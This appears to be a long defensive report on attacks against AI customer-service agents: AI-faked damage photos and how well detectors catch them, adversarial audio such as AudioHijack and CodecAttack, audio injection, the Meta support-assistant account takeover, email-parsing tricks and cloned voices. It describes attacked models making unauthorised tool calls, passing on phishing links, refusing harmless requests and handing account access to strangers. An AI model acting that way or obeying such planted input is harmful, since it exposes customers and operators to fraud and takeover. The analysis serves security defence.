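In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested the kinds of pictures that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as spoiled food, broken electronics, dented cars and receipts. They collected 200 real photos and had GPT-4o describe each one in detail, including flaws such as poor lighting. Six image generators then each produced a picture from every description. Four multimodal models judged all 1,400 pictures, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 each, half of them real.

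The people were right 64.8% of the time. They rejected 35.8% of the real pictures and accepted 34.6% of the generated ones. Against the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, they did no better than chance. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts, often because of creases and warping, which real till paper has. With damaged electronics, the category closest to a kettle, the bigger problem was accepting fakes, which they did 43.1% of the time.

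The four models never called a real photo fake, but on average they caught only 44.1% of the fakes, and only 5.9% of those generated by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Using several models together helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because all four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 10% expected from independent errors. Their stated confidence was also unreliable. GPT-5.1 was right in 65% of cases when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but in 29% when it rated it at 7.

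People and models tended to make different mistakes. All four models accepted a generated picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes, but one participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together. Combining their judgements would catch more fakes, but for 15.2% of the images, most people and most models were both wrong.

To test the detection of fake documents, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 600 fakes with GPT Image 2 for *SYNCRED-BENCH*, including receipts, invoices, order pages and chat screenshots, and collected 450 real images for comparison. They measured how many fakes each detector caught while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the real images. Fifteen multimodal models caught 10.5% on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught 69.5%, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.4. Three commercial detectors caught between 47% and 75%, and three open-source detectors caught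 under 5%. Twenty students, judging a sample one image at a time, caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real images. The models did especially badly when a fake imitated a photo of a screen, perhaps because glare and blur can cause similar visual flaws in real photos.

A detector's score on one set of images is a poor guide to its score on another. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on everyday scenes from ten mostly older generators, and it recognised 90% of the generated pictures. It recognised only 21% of the SynCred-Bench fakes. Newer models may do better, but they will also have to detect images from newer generators.

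Both 2026 studies used pictures generated from scratch. A customer who has the product is more likely to add fake damage to a real photo, as Bogg's customer did. Most of such a photo is genuine, and neither study measured how often people or models notice the altered part.

### What a false-alarm rate does to honest customers

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 rely on fakes. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. No detector in SynCred-Bench caught as large a share of fakes with false alarms limited to 5%.

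```
fakes flagged                    200 × 0.90  =  180
honest customers flagged       9,800 × 0.05  =  490
share of flags that are right    180 / 670   =  27%
```

Nearly three out of four flagged customers are honest because there are 49 honest claims for every fake one. The table applies the same calculation to the rates from the two studies.

| Detector | Fakes flagged, of 200 | Honest customers flagged, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
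|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Hive AI, a commercial detector, on Yang and colleagues' documents | 150 | 88 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on the same documents | 139 | 392 | 26% |
| Untrained people on Tan and colleagues' pictures | 131 | 3,508 | 4% |

The figures in the last column depend heavily on how common fakes are. If only 20 of the 10,000 claims were fake, only about 3% of the claims flagged by the detector in the example would be fake. Small tests also leave a lot of room for error. Hive AI's low false-alarm rate is based on four wrongly flagged images out of 450. A model that wrongly flags none of 200 real photos, as in Tan and colleagues' test, could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5% of real photos in wider use, or about 147 honest customers in the example.

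An operator that refused every flagged claim would therefore mostly reject customers whose kettles really are broken. It makes more sense to use the flag to trigger a second check. At 40 euros a kettle, the 180 flagged fakes are worth 7,200 euros, so checking all 670 flagged claims saves money only if each check is accurate and costs less than about 10.75 euros. For goods worth 3 euros the limit is about 80 cents, which is the problem the Chinese fruit seller faced.

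### Checks that do not depend on how the picture looks

Some image generators mark their output with a watermark (a hidden pattern in the pixels, such as Google's SynthID) or a signed record attached to the file under C2PA, an industry standard for documenting an image's origin. A detected mark is useful evidence, as Boll & Branch found, though an honest customer's photo might also carry one if they used an AI tool to brighten it. A missing mark proves very little because, as Tan and colleagues point out, not every commercial generator adds one, people can run open models that don't, and slightly reworking a picture with a second image model can remove a watermark without visibly changing the picture.

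With C2PA, a camera can also sign a photo when it takes it. Software can then detect later changes to the file, such as an added crack. But the signature only shows that a camera recorded the light in front of it. An attacker can photograph a fake displayed on a good screen, or a kettle he broke himself. Upload systems also often compress pictures and lose the attached data. A shop that insisted on signed photos would turn away honest customers whose phones cannot produce them.

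Asking for a live video or several angles makes a fake harder to produce, because the damage has to look right from every side. One platform worker in Zhang and colleagues' study said that people who send fakes usually cannot fabricate the extra pictures and videos. But a refusal proves little, since a merchant in the same study said that most customers decline to film themselves opening the parcel. Recorded video can also be faked. China Daily (2025) describes a crab seller in Suzhou who received a claim that six crabs had arrived dead, and Gülen (2025) reports that the supporting footage was fake. She recognised it because the crabs' anatomy did not make sense, which a shop agent might well have missed. Live calls are harder to fake, but Zhang and colleagues note that fraudsters have tools that feed prepared video into a phone's camera software. These checks also take honest customers'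 time and intrude on their privacy, and some customers have already thrown the broken item away. Fraudsters also say they have thrown the item away, as did one who claimed that sneakers worth over $600 had arrived scuffed and said there had been glass in the box.

A shop that requires a physical return and inspects the goods before it pays doesn't have to rely on the photograph. A fraudster can still send back a counterfeit or an empty box, but he can no longer get a refund and keep the kettle just by generating an image. Merchants noticed that people with false claims often refused to return or exchange the item. However, a customer whose kettle really is cracked has to pack it up and wait for her 40 euros, and for fresh food a return makes no sense. Bogg compromises by asking for the bag back only when the damage looks suspicious.

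Platforms use account history to decide who gets a quick refund because checking it takes no effort from the customer. This works against repeat offenders who use one account. A group with many accounts can build up a clean history on each and then use them to make false claims, especially if the first few claims are approved automatically. New customers and people who have had several bad deliveries also face more questions, even when their claims are honest.

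Shops could catch more fraudulent claims by pooling their records. A shared database of image fingerprints would have exposed the photo used in claims against four merchants, although an attacker can avoid a match by generating a new picture each time. Matching delivery addresses or devices is harder to evade but involves personal data, and ten of the 29 interviewees named privacy rules as an obstacle. Pooling would also spread any mistaken entry about an honest customer to other shops.

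Zhang and colleagues also propose putting a unique code or random pattern in each package, which customers would have to include in any photo of the damage. That would stop people from reusing old pictures or claiming for goods they never received. It would be less effective against a real buyer, who can photograph the intact item beside its code and edit in the damage later.

For a 40-euro kettle, it is probably sensible to pay most first claims quickly, limit how much an account can collect without review, and ask for a video call or a return when the account's history or the picture raises doubts. Some fakes will get through, but every extra request for proof leads some honest people to give up. The harm can go beyond a lost refund. Foley & Lardner's *When Recalls Go Rogue* warns that stricter proof requirements in product recalls are likely to reduce participation, so people keep using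 products the maker wants back.

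## Adversarial sound in voice calls

A customer who phones the kettle shop can't send a photo, so the agent receives only her voice and any other sound on the line. If one model processes this sound directly and answers in speech, an attacker can alter a recording so that a listener hears an ordinary request while the model produces a sentence or tool call the attacker chose. Researchers have done this reliably with open models. There is much less evidence that it works in real phone calls to closed commercial models, and lying about the kettle is a simpler option for a caller who only wants 40 euros.

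### Forcing an answer or fooling a transcript

Digital speech is a list of numbers called samples, typically 16,000 per second for these models, each representing the air pressure at one instant. The attacker runs the same kind of search as with photos, but changes samples instead of colour values. A 15-second clip has 240,000 samples, so the attacker can alter it in many ways that a listener hears only as faint noise or a slight echo.

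When a separate program transcribes the call, an attacker has to make it write words that nobody said. The language model then receives those words as ordinary customer text, and they stay in the log, where a supervisor can find them. A caller gains little from this attack because he could have said the words. The attack is more useful to someone who wants to make it appear that another person said them.

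When the model processes audio directly, an attacker can craft sound to produce a chosen answer rather than a chosen transcript. The command doesn't have to appear in any transcript, and the attacker can target an answer that the model should not give in response to any spoken request, such as confirmation that the caller has passed the identity check. This is harder than manipulating a transcript because the operator's instructions and the rest of the conversation steer the model toward other answers.

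Attacks on transcription programs already worked over internet calls by 2022. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) attacked four commercial speech recognition systems through five conferencing apps, including Zoom and Microsoft Teams. Using only the final transcripts, they achieved close to 100% success against Google's speech-to-text service with fewer than 1,500 queries. Most older attacks failed on all ten samples when the researchers sent them through Zoom. The researchers found that calling software compresses the sound, suppresses noise, filters out some frequencies and loses packets, so they designed their search for adversarial audio to account for those effects. Studies of audio language models have so far tested much less of this transmission process.

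### Changes that sound like an echo

The most thorough attack on models that take in sound directly is AudioHijack, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker alters a recording, such as a video or voice note, that someone else later gives to an assistant with their own question or request.

An attacker can't know what the user will ask, so the researchers optimised each altered audio clip against 100 different user instructions and tested it on 100 others. They also added a term to the loss that pushes the model to give the altered sound more weight than the user's words. In a comparison on one model, Voxtral-Mini, clips optimised for a single instruction produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of cases with new instructions, depending on the behaviour, while clips optimised for many instructions did so in more than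 77%.

AudioHijack hides its changes by passing each short stretch of the recording through a filter that resembles the echo of a room. The filters differ slightly from a natural echo, and those differences steer the model. The researchers measured the remaining distortion at about one seven-hundredth of the recording's power, but they compared the altered clip with an echoing copy of the original, so this figure excludes the echo itself. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) calls the signals inaudible, which is too strong, because a listener may well hear the echo but has no reason to find it suspicious.

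Chen, Wang and colleagues tested attacks on 13 open models that aimed to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing a harmless request, stating falsehoods, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona and making unauthorised tool calls. The attacks' average success rate on unseen instructions was between 79% and 96%, except on SpeechGPT, where it was 15% to 42%. This is probably because SpeechGPT converts sound into only 1,000 different tokens, which leaves the attacker few ways to adjust the input.

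Three of the models could use tools. The attacks made them search the web, download a file, or list the user's calendar entries and e-mail them to an outsider. The calendar attack worked 95% of the time on Ultravox but 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the e-mail.

The attack can work when only part of the recording is altered. In a test on the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip was enough in 58% of cases to make the model respond that it heard nothing. Altering 30 seconds raised this to 89%.

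AudioHijack is a white-box attack, meaning it needs the target model's architecture and internal parameters. The tests on commercial agents relied on transfer from related open models. Through the vendors' programming interfaces, the researchers sent three agents clips that had already worked on a local model.

| Commercial agent | Model used to build the clips | Unauthorised tool calls | Phishing link |
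|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft Azure) | Its open version | 58% | 67% |
| Voxtral-Mini (Mistral AI) | Its open version | 65% | 52% |
| Voxtral-Small (Mistral AI) | Open Voxtral-Mini | 41% | 14% |

Voxtral-Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model, so the attack can transfer between models that differ in some ways. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfer remains weak, especially between model families. The table also overstates the chance that a new clip would work, because they chose clips that had already succeeded locally. They reported the vulnerability to both companies.

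Warning the model about such attacks in its instructions, with examples, lowered their success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks.

### Noise played through the air

AudioHijack's clips reached the models as files. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perturbation still works after being played aloud in a room. They played four seconds of noise on a laptop speaker, recorded it with an iPhone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model whose parameters they had used to compute the noise.

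Noise optimised only for direct input never worked when played through the air. The search was then changed to shift the sound in time, add random noise and remove random frequency bands, so that the result would not depend on exact conditions. With all three steps, the model produced the target text in all ten trials. Removing frequency bands mattered most, since no version without that step succeeded. The attack also worked when the system instructions told the model to ignore background noise, although the target in that test was only the wake phrase "Hey Qwen".

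Attackers can more easily make the model mishear a caller than make it give a chosen answer. When Sadasivan and colleagues added noise computed for the attack directly to 2,000 speech clips, the model's transcripts differed from those of the clean clips by an average of 55 word errors per 100 words, compared with 21 for random noise of similar strength. In a smaller test, the attack also worsened transcription of audio played through the air and recorded.

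Sadasivan and colleagues tested compression as a defence by passing their noise through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs sound. The recording made through the air never worked afterwards, at any of the five compression levels. The original file worked half the time at the lightest level and never at the others. Since most calls and voice messages are already compressed in some form, the result suggested that operators had considerable protection, but the researchers warned that an attacker who knew about the compression could prepare for it.

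### An attack that survives compression

*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) presents CodecAttack, an adaptive attack. A codec compresses and restores sound, saving space by discarding detail that people barely notice. An ordinary adversarial perturbation puts much of its energy into that detail, while CodecAttack puts more of it into the part of the signal that the codec keeps.

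It does so by changing EnCodec's internal representation of a recording instead of the sound samples:

```
choose δ to minimise   L( F( C( D(z + δ) ), p ), t )
subject to             |δᵢ| ≤ ε   for every i
```

*z* is the list of numbers EnCodec uses to represent the recording, and δ is the change to that list. *D* is EnCodec's decoder, which turns the changed list back into sound. *C* compresses that sound with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, and then decompresses it. The other symbols mean the same as in the formula for photos.

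For about the first third of the search, the attack leaves out *C*. After that, it applies Opus in every second step at a random bitrate, so that the result does not depend on one bitrate. Opus provides no gradient, so the attack runs the real codec in the forward pass and computes gradients as if Opus had left the audio unchanged. Without this training against compression, the success rate on one set of music clips fell to zero at 32 kilobits per second (kbps) and below.

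Much of the result is due to EnCodec's decoder, which turns even random changes to the internal representation into sound with about 92% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs preserve the most detail. CodecAttack's perturbations had 88.4% of their energy in that range, compared with 70.1% for perturbations computed directly on the waveform. Opus preserved the two kinds about equally well within any one frequency range, so CodecAttack's advantage comes from having more of its energy below 4 kHz.

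Roh and colleagues report that CodecAttack had an average success rate of 85.5% on Opus at moderate bitrates, across three open models and three uses (a bank's voice agent, job interview screening and music classification). In the banking scenario, they also compared it with a waveform attack on one model. CodecAttack succeeded 80% to 88% of the time at the same bitrates, while the waveform attack never exceeded 26%, despite having the same training against compression and a similar amount of distortion.

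### The banking call

In the banking scenario, the attacker phones a bank's voice agent and plays a routine English request, such as a question about a balance. The perturbation is meant to make the model confirm a transfer, disclose account details, skip a security check, lift a fraud warning or write a tool call. Roh and colleagues ran 50 tests per model and counted a success only if the exact target text appeared in the answer. The table gives success rates in percent at their main setting.

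| Compression | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | Waveform attack on Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10 | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50 | 62 | 14 | 16 |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80 | 76 | 40 | 24 |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88 | 82 | 48 | 26 |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88 | 82 | 38 | 24 |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2 | 66 | 0 | 0 |

The attack also worked on MP3 audio, although it had not been trained on MP3. AAC stopped the attack on two of the three models, but AAC was much less effective against the same method in the music tests. Internet calls often carry speech at between 16 and 40 kbps, so the top two rows are a better guide to how the attack would perform in a call centre than the 85.5% average.

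Attack success also depends on how much distortion the attacker accepts. At the setting in the table, the distortion has about a quarter of the power of the speech. The words remain intelligible, but a listener would probably think the line was bad. The clips score 1.7 for quality on a standard scale that runs from about 1 to 4.5, compared with 3.2 for AudioHijack's speech clips. Halving the permitted change raises quality to 2.6 but lowers success at 128 kbps to 60%, 28% and 6% on the three models.

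CodecAttack requires access to the parameters of the model under attack. Clips built for one of the three models did not work on the other two. The method also appears to depend on language. With Mandarin speech and English instructions in the interview scenario, the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni was at most 21%, compared with 84% for English speech.

An ordinary telephone line typically uses another codec, G.711. Roh and colleagues list it among the channels an attacker might face, but they tested only Opus, MP3 and AAC. It is hard to predict how well CodecAttack would work over G.711. The codec takes 8,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 4 kHz, but CodecAttack has little energy in that range. Telephone networks often also weaken frequencies below about 300 Hz, which could weaken the attack because a third or more of its energy is below 400 Hz. An attacker could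 include both effects in the search, as the researchers did with Opus.

### What works on closed models

An attacker without access to the model's parameters can still add an audible instruction to the sound. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models, two of them closed. In one test, the user typed a question about a recording, but an attacker had inserted a different, spoken question into it. In another, the attacker inserted a sound without words. For example, a toilet flush behind a conversation about the time could make a model place the speakers in a bathroom instead of an office. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model resisted.

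| Model | Background sound | Spoken question | Spoken question, with a warning in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio (closed) | 26 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo (closed) | 32 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| SALMONN | 64 | 48 | 75 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19 | 94 | 96 |

GPT-4o-audio nearly always followed the voice in the recording. The injected questions were harmless, so this doesn't prove that it would pay a refund or disclose an address on command. Models that were better at following instructions tended to resist less, and the warning helped some models much more than others. Phi-4-Multimodal resisted 94% of the spoken questions in this test, but AudioHijack controlled the same model with hidden changes to the audio, so resistance to audible commands is weak evidence of resistance to hidden ones.

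On a phone call, an agent also can't protect itself by ignoring all spoken instructions, because the customer's request is itself a spoken instruction. It would have to work out which voice belongs to the customer.

Closed models can also fail when the attacker supplies the whole recording. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, placed forbidden requests inside stories read by a synthetic voice and obtained restricted answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash in 98.26% of cases. This jailbreak uses plain speech and requires no hidden signal.

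None of these experiments shows a hidden perturbation controlling a closed speech model with no open relative, such as OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. The Microsoft and Mistral agents are commercial products, but the attackers could study open versions of them or of a close relative. The closed models that Hou and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may resist audible instructions better.

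### The danger for a call centre

If only software answers the phone, a dishonest caller can use CodecAttack despite its heavy distortion, because no human is listening, and he can call again if the first attempt fails. His main problem is getting the model's parameters. If the operator runs an open model, or a lightly modified version of one, the public model is a good substitute to practise on. Operators that rent a closed model are much better protected against the published attacks.

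The caller must also prepare each clip before a live conversation and play it at a suitable moment, because Roh and colleagues needed about eight minutes on a powerful processor to make one. Faster methods may remove this limit. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) describes a network that produces a perturbation in under 7 milliseconds, with 97% success against a classifier of city sounds and 78% against one for short spoken commands. Both are much easier targets than a language model's full answer. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026) reports that Meng Chen, first author of the AudioHijack study, says his team has since injected such audio into a live voice chat, but that work is unpublished.

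Adversarial sound gives a caller almost no advantage in getting a refund on a kettle. The agent can't see the kettle, so a caller who calmly describes a nonexistent crack near the base gives it the same information as an honest customer. Forcing the model's answer is more useful where no plausible story should be enough, as with a transfer from someone else's bank account. Even there, making the model output that it has approved a transfer moves no money unless the surrounding software acts on that output.

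Harming an innocent caller is harder. The attacker has to get the sound into her call, perhaps from a loudspeaker in a station or a video playing in her room, and guess which company's agent she is talking to. The sound then has to work after passing through the air, her phone's noise suppression and the compression on the line. The noise that Sadasivan and colleagues recorded through the air stopped working once they compressed it with EnCodec or applied noise reduction at its full setting. Roh and colleagues tested compression but did not test sound played through the air. Disrupting her call looks more feasible than making the agent cancel her order, since the noise only has to make the agent mishear an order number, but few attackers would profit from that.

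An attack is more likely to reach an innocent customer through uploaded sound. If she sends the shop a voice note or video with someone else's music in the background, the altered sound arrives as a file rather than being played through the air, and AudioHijack was designed for this situation. Messaging apps often compress such files with Opus. CodecAttack can survive this compression, but its music clips were noticeably distorted. No one has yet shown a single clip that sounds natural and works with unknown requests, like AudioHijack's, and also survives compression, like CodecAttack's.

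An operator that uses direct audio can keep a separate transcript for comparison. Because these perturbations transfer poorly between models, a different transcription program would probably write down the harmless request that a person hears. If the transcript shows the caller asking for her balance but the system makes a tool call that transfers money, the mismatch would be a strong sign of an attack. The comparison would not detect a caller who asks aloud for something he should not have.

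## Identity checks and account recovery

An attacker who wants something from another customer's account often doesn't need altered audio or images. If the service agent accepts the attacker as the customer, it will use its ordinary tools on the attacker's behalf. Authentication and authorization should prevent this.

How much proof of identity an operator should require depends on the request. If someone gives a customer's name in a shop's chat and asks when her parcel will arrive, the order number is probably enough, since telling the wrong person does little harm. A request to change the email address on her account should require more proof. The shop sends password resets to that address, so whoever controls it can take over the account, including its saved cards and order history.

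A language model is poorly suited to judging who is asking or what that person is entitled to, because it has only the conversation as evidence, and a stranger can type the same words as the account owner. It can compare a date of birth with the customer's record, but ordinary code does this just as well, and an attacker can't gradually persuade the code to skip the check. A model may also accept a statement such as "this customer is already verified" without any evidence of who wrote it.

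### The Meta support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that would solve account problems "from start to finish", including password resets and changes to profile settings (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changes to contact information. The company had begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. People who cannot log in are the hardest customers to identify, because an impostor can also claim to have lost a password.

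A video that hackers posted on Telegram shows how they took over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the attacker using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be in or near the account owner's home town. He requested a password reset, chose to chat with Meta's AI support assistant and told it to link the account to his own email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him set a new password. The false location made automated account protections less likely to react, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot*.

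By returning the code, the attacker showed only that he could read mail at the new address, not that he owned the account. He never needed anything that belonged to the account's owner, such as a code sent to the old address.

Meta told the state of Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, which works out at roughly 450 accounts a day. The true number for that period may be lower, because Meta's count may include accounts whose real owners reset the password. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the company counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from a phone) and had probably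 been entered by an outsider. The abuse may also have started before 17 April. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites reporting that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March.

Two-factor authentication seems to have stopped the takeovers. Attackers could request a password reset on a protected account but could not log in afterwards. Meta and the hackers agree on this, although CPO Magazine mentions victims who believed the assistant had bypassed their second factor.

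The hackers mainly wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. They also defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama account but disputed that the hacker had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

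Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and cancelled every reset link the tool had produced. It then locked the affected accounts until their owners authenticated and chose new passwords. It plans to have the software compare the address a person gives with the one on the account before relaunching the tool, and it is reviewing similar recovery procedures on its other services. The Next Web reports that more users lost access the day after Meta declared the problem fixed, and that hackers on Telegram said the method still worked. Some of those accounts may have been taken over before the fix. Victims could not reach a human representative, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

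### A deceived model or a missing check

Meta blames ordinary software, writing in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" but that a bug in "a separate code path" meant the system did not properly compare the two email addresses. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, quotes the same explanation from the copy sent to Maine. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection, and advises companies not to connect a support bot to anything that allows an account takeover in one step. SecurityWeek calls it a "confused deputy" problem, a decades-old term for cases where an outsider gets a program to use its high privileges on the outsider's behalf.

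Others attribute more of the problem to the model. The Decoder repeats a comparison with SQL injection, in which a database runs text it should only have stored. The comparison fits badly, because the attacker's message was an ordinary request and the assistant understood it correctly. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick. He may be right, but the message in the published video used hardly any trickery beyond claiming to own the account.

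On the published evidence, the attacks succeeded mainly because the software did not compare the addresses. If a plain web form had passed the new address to the same software, the attackers would have got their reset links just as easily. With that check in place, even a completely deceived assistant could not have sent a link to a stranger.

But most of that evidence comes from Meta, which has an interest in blaming a bug rather than the product. Meta also chose to let an assistant handle account recovery for people who had not logged in. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, told CPO Magazine that the industry worries about what AI says and too little about "whether AI should be allowed to do what it's trying to do".

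### When two programs read one message differently

Some agents do check identity, but attackers get round the check. Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report security flaws, presented a collection of such failures at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. In *Hacking AI customer service agents*, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report that the work earned over $50,000 in rewards within a few weekends, without automated scanning tools. They don't say how many agents they tested, so their work can't show how common the flaws are.

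Several flaws arise in email because some agents treat the sender's address as proof of identity. In the simplest case, an agent accepted a forged sender address, opened the victim's account and copied the attacker on its reply. Other operators verified senders, but an email can carry more than one sender address. The mail software approved an address the attacker owned, while the agent used the victim's address to look up the account.

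An attacker can even make the victim's mailbox send the shop's AI agent an instruction. While her out-of-office reply is on, he sends her an email that appears to come from the shop's address, with the instruction in the subject line. Her mail system automatically replies to the shop and repeats the subject. The reply passes every check of the sender because it comes from her mailbox.

Email addresses may also contain comments, which mail software ignores. In one case, the attacker authenticated as himself, using an email address that had the victim's address in a comment. The operator's account lookup treated the comment as a second search term and returned the victim's profile.

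Comments also defeated a limit on guessing. One agent stopped accepting codes after a few wrong attempts, but writing the same address with a different comment allowed three more, because the software counted it as a new address. Generating a new code for every attempt only slows guessing, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire consider the attack futile in that case. Guessing a fixed four-digit code takes about 5,000 attempts on average, and guessing one that changes every time takes 10,000. With six digits, the averages are 500,000 and a million.

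The phone line sometimes had no working limit on guesses, even where the chat did. Some automated phone systems trust the caller's number, which a caller can fake, and others ask for short facts from the customer's record. On one line, the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number. There are only 10,000 possibilities, and if the phone system resets its count of wrong guesses with every call, an attacker can hang up, call back and keep guessing.

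Having a human representative approve the agent's actions may not help, because an attacker can also manipulate what the representative sees. Support software often displays quoted lines in an email as separate earlier messages, so an attacker can type a fake quotation that makes it look as if staff have already approved a refund ($4,200 in the researchers' example). An email can also contain a formatted version with a normal request, which the representative reads, and a plain-text version with the attacker's instruction, which the agent processes. Invisible text has the same effect, and so does a linked image if the attacker's server sends people one picture and the agent another.

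The operator's own accounts are also at risk. An agent that reads the support inbox can read the login codes that other services send there. In one demonstration, an attacker sent a forged email with instructions for handling the next message from such a service. The attacker then requested a real password reset, and the agent gave the attacker the code.

Most of these failures happen because two components read the same input differently:

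| Input | How one component reads it | How another reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email with two sender addresses | The mail check uses the attacker's address | The account lookup uses the victim's |
| Address with a comment | Mail software ignores the comment | The account lookup searches for it |
| Same address, written differently | The attempt counter starts again from zero | The account lookup finds the same customer |
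| Faked quotation | Mail software delivers it as the sender's own text | The support console shows it as a message from staff |
| Email in two versions | The representative sees the formatted version | The agent processes the plain text |

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out that neither program is technically wrong in how it reads the address comment. Such flaws are therefore hard to find by testing one component at a time, and a better language model would not remove most of them. The out-of-office trick has a different cause. Every component identifies the same sender, but the system treats every message from her mailbox as her own request.

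### Cloned voices

Some banks identify callers by their voice. The software turns a few seconds of speech into a vector and compares it with one stored when the customer enrolled:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
accept the caller if similarity ≥ threshold
```

Here *a* is the caller's vector and *b* is the stored one. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The operator sets the threshold so that the software very rarely accepts a stranger.

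A stranger with a voice-cloning program can get past a voice identity check. In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox recorded five minutes of his own speech, cloned it with a free service from ElevenLabs, and used the clone to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. He could see his balance and recent transactions, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

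In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They tested the clones on a voice verifier set to accept only one stranger in 10,000.

| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
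|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two recordings of the same real person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the verifier has to accept scores in that range, and many clones fell within it. The one-in-10,000 figure does not apply to clones because it describes strangers speaking in their own voices.

Hong and colleagues trained the verifier in this experiment themselves, although they write of commercial verification systems, and their set-up did not include a phone line. A bank's system could do better or worse. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, cite independent audits in which cloned speech also got past voice checks that banks were using.

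An operator can add a detector for synthetic speech, but it may work only on the cloning programs it was trained on. Hong and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to accept clones as often as it rejects real speakers. Their best detector had a rate of 0.83% on the three programs used to train it. On 326 clips that included speech from eight other programs, the rate rose to 24.84%, so the detector would accept about one clone in four and reject about one honest customer in four. Background noise also raised the rate, to 16.24%, though training on noisy recordings brought that down to 2.55%.

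The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written for government services, allow some use of faces and fingerprints together with a physical device but forbid voice comparison. Banks don't have to follow these rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that relying on voiceprints was "a crazy thing to still be doing". American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* found banks reconsidering how far to rely on biometrics. Change seems slow, though. The consumer blog Scamicide's *Scam of the day* (2026) complained in February that many banks still offered voice verification and called it safe.

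Dropping voice checks doesn't solve the problem if the replacement is weaker. Kamel and colleagues note that systems that lock out a real customer usually fall back on PINs, security questions or a conversation with staff, the methods that voice checks were supposed to replace.

### Checks outside the model

The operator can leave the conversation to the agent and the decision to ordinary software. In the kettle shop, a customer's request for a new email address might go like this:

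```
Request         change the email address on account 58213 to new@example.com
Code goes to    the phone number already on file for 58213
Code works for  this change on this account, once, within 10 minutes
Wrong guesses   count against 58213 in chat, email and phone calls together
Afterwards      notices to all contact details on file, then a waiting period
```

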